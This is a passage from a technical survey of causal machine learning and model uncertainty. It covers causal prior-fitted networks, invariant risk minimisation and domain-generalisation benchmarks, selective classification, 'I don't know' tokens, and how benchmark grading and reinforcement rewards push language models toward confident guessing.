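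Robertson and colleagues let the simulator include cases like this so that the network's predictions would widen when the data cannot determine the answer. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) instead restrict their simulator to worlds in which the measured variables account for all the confounding. They prove that, as the table grows, the average of the ideal prediction converges to the true value if and only if the simulator's worlds are all identifiable. On the coffee data, such a network would in effect apply the back-door formula and confidently predict 0.5, which is correct in the sleep-first world but wrong in the coffee-first one.

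CausalPFN also differs in that it predicts a distribution over the average outcome for a given kind of person under a given treatment. When the outcome is yes-or-no, that average is a probability, so this is a second-order prediction. Bengs and colleagues traced the difficulty of training such predictions to the lack of observed probabilities. A simulator avoids this problem because it can calculate the true average for use as the training target. The resulting uncertainty is accurate for the simulator's worlds, but not necessarily for the real one.

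Do-PFN is a small network with 7.3 million parameters, trained for two days on a single graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated datasets for each of six graphs. It predicted the results of interventions better than a copy trained on the same simulator to predict ordinary observations, and about as well as methods given the true graph. When an unmeasured common cause made the effect unidentifiable, its prediction intervals widened and stayed calibrated. However, these datasets resemble the ones it trained on. In the two tests with real data, the answers used for scoring came from a model fitted to a widely accepted graph, not from an experiment.

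Stith and colleagues compared the networks on data based on a US job-training programme, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects are known. Cresswell, one of the researchers, is also an author of CausalPFN. The table shows the relative error in the average effect for comparison groups from two surveys. A method that always answered zero would have an error of 1. CausalFM, a third pretrained network, predicts the treatment effect directly. The T-learner fits separate predictors for treated and untreated people and subtracts their outputs. Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them.

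| Method | Error, first survey | Error, second survey | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 |
| T-learner | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 | not reported |

CausalPFN was competitive with the older methods, while Do-PFN and CausalFM recovered only a small part of the effect. The benchmark was built without hidden confounding, which matches CausalPFN's assumption. The difference in time is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the T-learner's half hour went to automatic tuning, for which Stith and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each of its two predictors.

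When the assumption fails, the ranking of the networks changes. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) includes a front-door setting, in which a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome but the treatment works only through a measured intermediate variable. CausalPFN's error rose from 0.21 in the back-door setting to 0.49 in the front-door setting, while Do-PFN's barely changed (0.36 and 0.37). A network built around the correct formula for the front-door setting had an error of 0.23. In the back-door setting, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction and combined with a standard causal estimator had an error of 0.14, lower than all three causal networks. Choosing the right formula for the problem still mattered more than causal pretraining.

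The simulator can also bias the answers in less obvious ways. Random causal models may contain little confounding on average, and a network trained on them would then tend to leave too much of the raw association in its estimates. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) analyses this prior-induced bias. Stith and colleagues describe a correction for it, but note that nobody has published a study of which simulators make good priors for these networks. Another response is to let users supply what they know. A 2026 model called Use What You Know feeds a partly filled table of which variables cause which others into its attention mechanism, so a user could specify, for example, that sleep came before coffee.

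Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, use the simulator to generate both outcomes for the same person, with and without the treatment, which no real dataset contains. Earlier networks learned the two outcomes separately, which in effect treated them as independent. If each outcome has a standard deviation of σ among similar people and the correlation between the outcomes is r, the individual effect has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r). With σ = 1, the variance is 2 if the outcomes are independent and 0.4 if r = 0.8. Assuming independence when r is really 0.8 would therefore make the treatment's effect on individuals look much less predictable than it is.

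They retrained three networks to predict both outcomes jointly. On five semi-synthetic datasets, Do-PFN's typical relative error in the average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.31. CausalPFN's estimates did not improve significantly, partly because predicting pairs required a much coarser grid of possible values. They also used real data on twins, treating one twin's outcome as the other's counterfactual. Joint training reduced the squared error of all the networks by 22% to 48%, compared with earlier versions that relied on a guessed correlation. However, twins only approximate the same person under both conditions, and even a randomised trial cannot reveal the true correlation, so the correlation the networks learn comes largely from the simulator. Danisman and colleagues conclude that these networks currently "do not solve causal inference".

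### Variables from pixels and text

Coffee, sleep and headaches were already separate columns in a table, but a camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and no single pixel is useful as a causal variable. Causal representation learning therefore tries to find the variables as well as the arrows between them. It assumes that hidden variables z, such as the positions of objects and the direction of the light, produce the image x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(z), and it tries to recover z from x.

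Passive images also can't determine which variables a network should use to describe a scene. Suppose that an object's horizontal and vertical positions vary independently, each with the same normal distribution. Its positions along axes rotated by 45 degrees would also be independent and normally distributed, and would describe every image equally well. The images therefore provide no basis for choosing between the two pairs. But if someone moves the object only horizontally, one variable changes in the original description and both change in the rotated one.

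Most positive results therefore rely on interventions or on changes in conditions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises several of them, which replace one assumption with another. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allowed almost any function g and did not need to know which variable each intervention changed, but they assumed that the hidden variables affect one another linearly, with normally distributed noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) dropped the linearity assumption and worked out which ambiguities remain. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, with the same background noise in both.

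Even the strongest of these results typically guarantee recovery of the variables only up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. One of the network's internal numbers may track horizontal position, but the guarantee doesn't supply that name or establish whether the number is in centimetres or in some distorted unit. A person has to attach the names before anyone can ask the network a causal question in words.

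*Beyond identifiability* (2026) notes that when each intervention changes a single hidden variable, the number of conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. Interventions that change several variables at once need fewer conditions in principle. For instance, four conditions are enough to give each of ten variables a different pattern of changes. But these interventions are harder to analyse because their effects overlap. Most of the theory also assumes unlimited data, and methods with guarantees for finite samples have been slower to develop.

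Text seems easier because words already name many of the variables that people care about, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that these are often the variables with separate mechanisms. But it is hard to intervene on one variable in a text without changing others. An editor can rewrite a film review to change its tone and keep its subject, but the length, vocabulary and level of detail will probably change too. A method that assumes the editor changed only one variable could then merge several into a single variable labelled "tone".

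## Does built-in causal structure help when conditions change?

Causal structure lets a network answer questions about interventions, and many researchers hope it will also keep predictions accurate when a model moves to a new hospital, country or year. They rely on the assumption behind modular networks, that mechanisms can change separately. When conditions change, most mechanisms stay the same, but correlations that depend on the changed ones may weaken or reverse. A predictor that uses only the causes of its target should therefore keep working as long as the mechanism that produces the target doesn't change.

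*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most of camels show deserts, so a network can reach a low training loss by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. A classifier that used only the animal's shape would get this photograph right.

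### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for relationships that stay stable across environments, meaning sets of training data collected under different conditions. For example, 80% of cow photographs might show grass in one country and 90% in another. Engineers usually mix such sets, which makes grass look like a good clue, but keeping them separate reveals that the clue is unstable because the percentage changes.

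One of their examples has three variables. A cause X₁ has variance s, the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂, an effect of Y, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both is

Ŷ = X₁ / (s + 1) + sX₂ / (s + 1)

Ordinary training gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with s = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with s = 20. The model therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y, and its predictions would be far off wherever something other than Y set X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is Ŷ = X₁ in every environment.

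IRM splits a network into a representation Φ and a final classifier w, and requires the same w to be the best possible one in every training environment. This is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the network minimises

Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ [dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1]² }

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The term in square brackets is the slope of the loss when the network's output is multiplied by a number w close to 1. If rescaling the output could lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty. In the example, a prediction from X₂ alone has the right scale at a weight of 0.952 when s = 10 and at 0.976 when s = 20, so no single weight avoids the penalty. Among all linear predictors from X₁ and X₂, only Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0 avoid it in both environments, and Ŷ = 0 has a much higher loss.

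For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments guarantees invariance across all environments. A representation that keeps ten independent combinations of 100 inputs needs more than 100 training environments for this guarantee. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

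One of those experiments used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test environment.

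### Tests on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of IRM's four inventors, then compared IRM with carefully tuned ordinary training. They ran nine methods on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

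Someone has to choose settings such as λ without knowing what the test domain will look like. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried choosing them with held-out data from the training domains, by leaving out each training domain in turn, and with labelled data from the test domain. They did not consider the third method a valid way to compare methods of training. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training and then for IRM, averaged over the choice of test domain. The wild animal photographs come from several locations.

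| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits | Wild animals | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0%, 51.8% | 47.2%, 47.9% | 67.0%, 66.0% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2%, 36.3% | 46.2%, 44.0% | 63.8%, 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5%, 70.2% | 52.7%, 50.9% | 68.9%, 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on coloured digits only when the settings were chosen using labelled data from the test domain. On the wild-animal dataset, the one closest to the cows and camels example, it was 0.7 points ahead in one comparison and about two points behind in the others. No method's average was more than one point above that of ordinary training, however the settings were chosen. Most of IRM's deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, so the average does not show that IRM is generally worse.

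IRM may have had little to correct in these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, except for the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ordinary training does well on photographs because people label them by looking at them, and this process is much the same everywhere. The ordinary networks also benefited from data augmentation, which randomly crops and recolours training images and can remove some misleading clues without any causal theory.

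Average accuracy can also hide an improvement in the worst case, where causal theory predicts one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a method that tries to separate the causes of the label from its effects. On real datasets, the method's average accuracy was similar to its competitors', but its accuracy in the worst domain was the highest. All of these comparisons measured accuracy and did not test whether confidence stayed reliable.

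### Causal features in tables

In tabular data, unlike in images, experts can often sort the features into causes and effects. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted features this way for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they compared predictors trained on all features, on features that almost certainly influence the target, and on a wider "arguably causal" set.

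One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. Only four of the 25 features, including education and former smoking, counted as clearly causal. The wider set had 17 features, including obesity and diet, which influence diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results and 468,000 more to check them.

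Predictors that used all features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in both the old and the new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. From the old to the new domains, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than the full models' in seven tasks and less in only one, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the most common answer. Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the target, which are risky to use according to causal theory. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

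IRM and four other causal training methods were no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could be run. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, in case they had misclassified some features, but almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were in a task that involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill being tested improved the predictions, although that skill is clearly a cause of the result.

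The causal models often had very little information. To predict hospital mortality, they used five of 7,491 features. This helps explain their low accuracy. It may also explain some of their instability, because a model that always predicts the most common answer loses accuracy when that answer becomes less common.

These results are consistent with the theory, in which the causal predictor is guaranteed only to minimise the largest possible loss over all interventions on the features. Under a mild shift, a predictor that also uses symptoms can do much better. The guarantee requires the data to include every direct cause of the target, and the mechanism that produces the target to stay the same. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that these assumptions hold in ordinary tabular data. Causal effects can vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much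 more in Tennessee than in California.

### When causal features win

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) defends the theory by examining which features were stable in the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors. Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in a task about income, were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains. For many other features, that relationship hardly changed. A causal mechanism should be stable, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded common causes distorted the relationships. The full models did better because they could use the stable non-causal features.

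They also simulated a target

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features and s is 1 in training. A linear model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and a model with only x did better when s became −1. The equation also shows how large the shift has to be. If the features are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance v, the expected squared errors with unlimited training data are

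all features: 1 + (1 − s)²v,  causal feature only: 1 + s²v

With v = 1, the model that uses all the features has an error of 1.04 at s = 0.8 and 5 at s = −1, while the causal model has errors of 1.64 and 2. The causal model has the lower error only when s is below 1/2, so the other features have to lose more than half of their effect before ignoring them reduces the error.

This simulation tests stability more than causality, because r helps to produce y just as x does. Knowing whether a feature is causal helps prediction only if it indicates which relationships will last. Machlanski and colleagues say the expert labels were a poor guide to this, which supports the theory but also shows how hard it is to apply.

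A few labelled examples from the new domain can help when causal knowledge doesn't settle which features to use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and few examples from the new one. Suppose doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the disease still work the same way, one symptom looks different, and nobody knows whether a second symptom does. Causal knowledge leaves two candidate feature sets, the causes alone or the causes with the second symptom. The doctors can train a predictor on each set using the old data, then use the new examples to choose between the two predictors.

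If the best candidate's expected error is lower than the second-best's by Δ, choosing the best takes roughly log(number of candidates)/Δ new examples. With far fewer, no algorithm can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited old data. Learning from the new domain alone takes about d/ε examples to come within ε of the lowest possible error, where d is the number of features. Choosing among good candidates can reduce this to about d. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is 20 examples instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. This reduction requires a candidate that predicts well in the new domain, enough old data to train it, and limits on how far the inputs shift.

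Kostin and colleagues also prove that, in linear causal models, large shifts in mechanisms produce large values of Δ, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot. They say ordinary training often wins on benchmarks because the training domains usually do not reveal which features are stable, and because the stable features may predict poorly on their own.

### What robustness requires

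The benchmarks cover a small number of natural shifts. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent has to know to cope with a very large number. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. A shift is either an intervention that changes a variable independently of the others, for example by fixing its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it. Its regret is the difference between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff.

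They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, its decisions determine the full causal model of every variable that affects the payoff. This holds for almost all environments, and the barometer can illustrate how it works. Suppose that an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without looking outside, and that carrying one is best whenever the probability of rain is above 50%. An experimenter announces that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise push the barometer needle down. If the agent starts carrying an umbrella at q = 0.2, then

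0.2 + 0.8 × P(rain | do(reading = low)) = 0.5

so the probability of rain after pushing the needle down is 0.375. If the agent switches at the same q when the machine pushes the needle up instead, its decisions show that the needle does not affect rain. By mixing other interventions in the same way, the experimenter can reconstruct the rest of the model.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This covers classification and forecasting but excludes most tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly on its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but have not proved it.
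- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent must handle interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe.
- Whoever reconstructs the model must know how the payoff works.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions still determine an approximate causal model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

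This kind of robustness therefore requires causal knowledge, but a designer doesn't necessarily have to build it in, because the theorem applies to any architecture and training method. The theorem also doesn't require a recognisable causal graph inside the network, because it concerns what someone could work out from the agent's decisions. But it doesn't guarantee that training will produce causal knowledge, because the causal hierarchy theorem still limits what a network can learn from passive data. Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with this, because a predictor that transfers between a few groups of patients doesn't have to cope with every possible intervention.

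### Causal structure in ordinary transformers

Data recorded over time supply some of the missing information, because causes come before their effects. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained ordinary transformers to forecast the next values of several variables from their past values, with no causal term in the loss. They then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each earlier value. Their theorem states that variable j directly affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

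E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂Xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0

In words, changing the earlier value of j while holding the rest of the past fixed must change the predicted distribution of i. The theorem assumes that no hidden variable creates misleading dependencies, that no effect is instantaneous, that the model's input goes far enough back, and that separate causal influences do not cancel out exactly. It applies to any model that fits the distribution correctly, not only transformers.

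In simulations, the researchers kept the strongest links for each variable and compared them with the true graph. The transformer matched or beat standard causal discovery methods overall, and did clearly better with many variables, long delays or changing conditions. Its accuracy improved with more data, although simpler methods needed less data for linear relationships. In deep transformers, the attention weights were a poor guide to the causal graph, so the researchers traced forecasts back through the whole network instead. The user has to decide how many links to keep.

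Hidden variables caused the transformer to report false links, and it did worse as their number grew. If a dataset contained barometer readings and rain but not air pressure, this method would report that the readings cause rain. Wang and colleagues reduced such errors by passing the transformer's graph to an older algorithm designed for hidden causes. Their main tests measured how well they recovered the graph, so the results do not show that the forecasts would stay accurate after an intervention.

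Text has many hidden causes, such as a writer's mood or purpose. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied how a transformer might infer one. Their data consisted of groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each variable was either plus or minus, and each effect matched the cause with probability p. The three contexts had different symbols and different values of p (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). In one context, they never trained the model to predict the cause after it had seen both effects. To do this correctly, the model had to apply what it had learned in the other two contexts.

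With p = 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause 80% likely. Two plus effects make it 94% likely, because their log-odds add, and two conflicting effects leave it at 50%. The 45 trained transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, followed these rules fairly closely in the case they hadn't been trained on. Their error there was about ten times their overall error but still far below a random baseline's, and they gave two agreeing effects too little weight. One direction in the activations represented whether the evidence favoured plus or minus. The final layer normalisation, which rescales activations, then strengthened the prediction when two effects agreed.

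Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the activations along this direction as the network ran. Its predictions for the cause and the unseen effect then moved together, nearly as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the cause is 80% likely to be plus, the unseen effect should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The network therefore used this internal belief to make its predictions, rather than merely containing information that correlated with it.

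This still doesn't show that the network had learned which variable was the cause. The symbols could follow exactly the same distribution if one effect caused the middle variable, which then caused the other effect. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their data cannot settle the middle variable's causal role and that the results do not transfer directly to large models. The cause also appeared explicitly in much of the training data, whereas a writer's purpose never appears as a separate token in a language model's training text.

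## Can a model be built to recognise the limits of its knowledge?

The small transformers in Mohammadpour and Franke's experiments used an internal belief about a hidden cause to predict the next symbol. Self-knowledge requires a different estimate, of whether the model's own answer is likely to be right. This estimate is useful only if it affects what the model does. The simplest option is abstention, where the model declines to answer or passes the case to someone else.

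Two numbers describe how well a model abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Answering fewer cases usually lowers the risk, so a fair comparison of two methods uses the same coverage for both.

### A trained reject output

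The usual method, softmax response, takes a trained network and rejects every input whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argued that a network should instead learn to reject while it learns to classify. They compare two students preparing for an exam on ten topics, where each may choose five questions. One studies only the five easiest topics, and the other has to study all ten. The first will probably get the higher grade, and a network that may skip hard cases could likewise devote its capacity to the rest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls SelectiveNet the first work to address the problem deliberately through the architecture.

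SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head f gives the class. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if this number is above 0.5. An auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but only during training. For a target coverage c, the network minimises

α { Σ g(x) ℓ(f(x), y) / Σ g(x) + λ [max(0, c − average g)]² } + (1 − α) × average of ℓ(h(x), y)

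where ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example. The fraction is the selective risk, so the network can lower it by giving a small g to examples it gets wrong. The squared term stops it from rejecting everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so falling ten points short of the target coverage adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the loss. They set α to 0.5, which gives the auxiliary head half of the weight. Without that head, the network would start concentrating on part of the training set before it had learned useful features, and would settle on the wrong part.

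The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10. Each row below the first required its own trained SelectiveNet.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

Most of the improvement comes from rejecting uncertain photographs, which an ordinary network can already do. When softmax response, which rejects the photographs an ordinary network is least confident about, is used to reject 2,000 of the 10,000 test photographs, the network misclassifies 84 of the rest. SelectiveNet, which learns during training which photographs to reject, misclassifies 69 at the same rejection rate.

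The built-in selection rule also needed a correction after training, because its coverage on new photographs differed from the target. A SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test set. The ordinary network, with a threshold chosen on its training images, answered 60%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore choose the final threshold on held-out images, which don't need labels. With 5,000 of these images, the coverage has a 95% chance of being within two percentage points of the target.

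*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng and colleagues, 2022) then examined which part of the design was responsible for the improvement. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SelectiveNet's selection head gave an error of 6.00% at 80% coverage. Selecting by softmax confidence instead lowered the error to 4.47%. Feng and colleagues concluded that training with a reject option had produced a better classifier, but that the selection head selected predictions less well than softmax confidence did. They found the same for designs that add an extra "abstain" class. A likely reason is that a large network gets nearly all of its training examples right, which leaves the selection head few mistakes to learn from.

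*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) improves the selection head by using softmax confidence to guide its training. On ImageNet, this head did much better than older designs, even when those used softmax confidence for selection, but it did not have the same advantage on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that ImageNet's greater variety makes softmax confidence better calibrated during training, and so a better guide for the head. A trained reject output can therefore help, but in this design it still depends on the softmax confidence it was meant to replace.

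### An "I don't know" token

Since a language model's classes are tokens, a reject output can be one more token. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" token, or IDK for short, to existing models and continued their training on ordinary text. Nobody had to label which facts the models knew. Whenever a model's top prediction is wrong, the training target moves partly from the correct token to IDK:

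target = (1 − λ) × correct token + λ × IDK,  λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 50% and "France" 30%. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.5) = 0.2, so the target is 80% "France" and 20% IDK. If "France" had only 1%, λ would be 0.49. When the correct token has the highest probability, λ is zero and the loss is the ordinary log loss plus a penalty, −log(1 − p(IDK)), for any probability the model gives to IDK.

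A model can learn to prefer IDK even though the correct token always keeps at least half of the target, because the correct token changes from case to case while IDK stays the same. Suppose a model has no information about people's birthdays and λ is close to a half each time. The best output then gives IDK about 50% and each of the 365 dates about 0.14%.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The table converts their precision and recall on two sets of factual questions into counts per 1,000 questions. The confidence threshold uses the probability of the first token in the original model's answer. Semantic entropy, also added afterwards, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and declines to answer if no group contains a majority of them.

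| Method | TriviaQA: right, wrong, declined | PopQA: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 520, 480, 0 | 355, 645, 0 |
| Confidence threshold | 411, 173, 416 | 206, 113, 681 |
| Semantic entropy | 525, 241, 234 | 204, 93, 703 |
| IDK token | 520, 197, 283 | 205, 57, 738 |

On TriviaQA, the IDK token removed 283 wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it removed 588 wrong answers but also 150 right ones, more than 40% of those the original model got right. Semantic entropy performed fairly close to the IDK token on both datasets, but it has to sample many answers per question. Continued training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the new loss rather than from extra facts.

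The loss does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It moves probability to the IDK token whenever the next token is hard to predict, which in ordinary text is often because the writer could have continued in many ways. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names, where there is a fact to know. When they tested the model on summarisation, they had to ignore the IDK token because it was likely to appear in any longer text. The summaries were then only slightly worse than the original model's.

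Training can also collapse. Without the penalty on IDK and the factor of ½, the model learned to predict IDK everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, broke down because they initially gave IDK a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right, and neither model fully recovered.

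### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Graded this way on PopQA, the original Mistral model would beat the version with the IDK token by 355 points to 205. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading is a main reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, so developers who choose the model with the best scores choose one that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader and can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

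The falsehoods themselves begin earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning a language model into a classifier that has to distinguish valid statements from errors. The test set is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They show that

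model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Take a set of birthdays that never appeared in the training text. No classifier can do better than chance on them, so its error rate is 50%. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so the model's error rate is at least about 1 − 1/364 − δ, which is nearly 100%. A related theorem says that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid all these errors by always producing "I don't know", but it would then be a very poor model of the text.

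A base model can therefore be calibrated without being truthful. If it doesn't know someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its probabilities are as good as they can be, but any date it outputs is almost certainly wrong. The later stages of training have to teach it not to output one, and the way models are graded makes this harder.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

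q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and declining are equally good. Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for the same reason.

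With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the ranking of the two Mistral models on PopQA reverses. The original scores 355 − 3 × 645 = −1,580 points per 1,000 questions, and the one with the IDK token scores 205 − 3 × 57 = 34. OpenAI published a similar comparison of its own models in September 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini has slightly higher ordinary accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3, the scores per 100 questions would be −201 for o4-mini and −56 for GPT-5-thinking-mini, so even GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher by declining every question.

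The threshold has to be explicit because people disagree about how bad an error is. A model suited to a quiz would guess too readily for a hospital, and if a test leaves the penalty unstated, no single model can be the best for every user. Kalai and colleagues want models to show behavioural calibration, which means answering exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy across thresholds, without requiring the model to state a probability. But changing the grading changes only the incentive, and a model can respond to it only if it has a usable estimate of q.

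### Rewards for honest confidence

Training by reinforcement learning raises the same problem. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, guessing pays. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c along with its answer and subtract a Brier score from the reward:

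R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q − [q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²] = 2qc − c²

Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward is highest at c = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. When c = q, the expected reward is q², which rises with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

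That second property depends on the choice of score. Log loss is also proper, but subtracting it from the reward would give an honest model an expected reward of q + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). This is −0.31 at q = 0.27 and zero at q = 0. A model whose best answer had a 27% chance of being right would get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for an error never exceeds 1.

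When a model states its confidence in an answer, someone else still has to decide whether to use the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make that decision itself, using the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. The user writes a target in the prompt, such as 0.9, and the model has to answer or abstain so that at least that share of its answers are right. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. Some researchers concluded that a single model lacked the capacity to follow every target.

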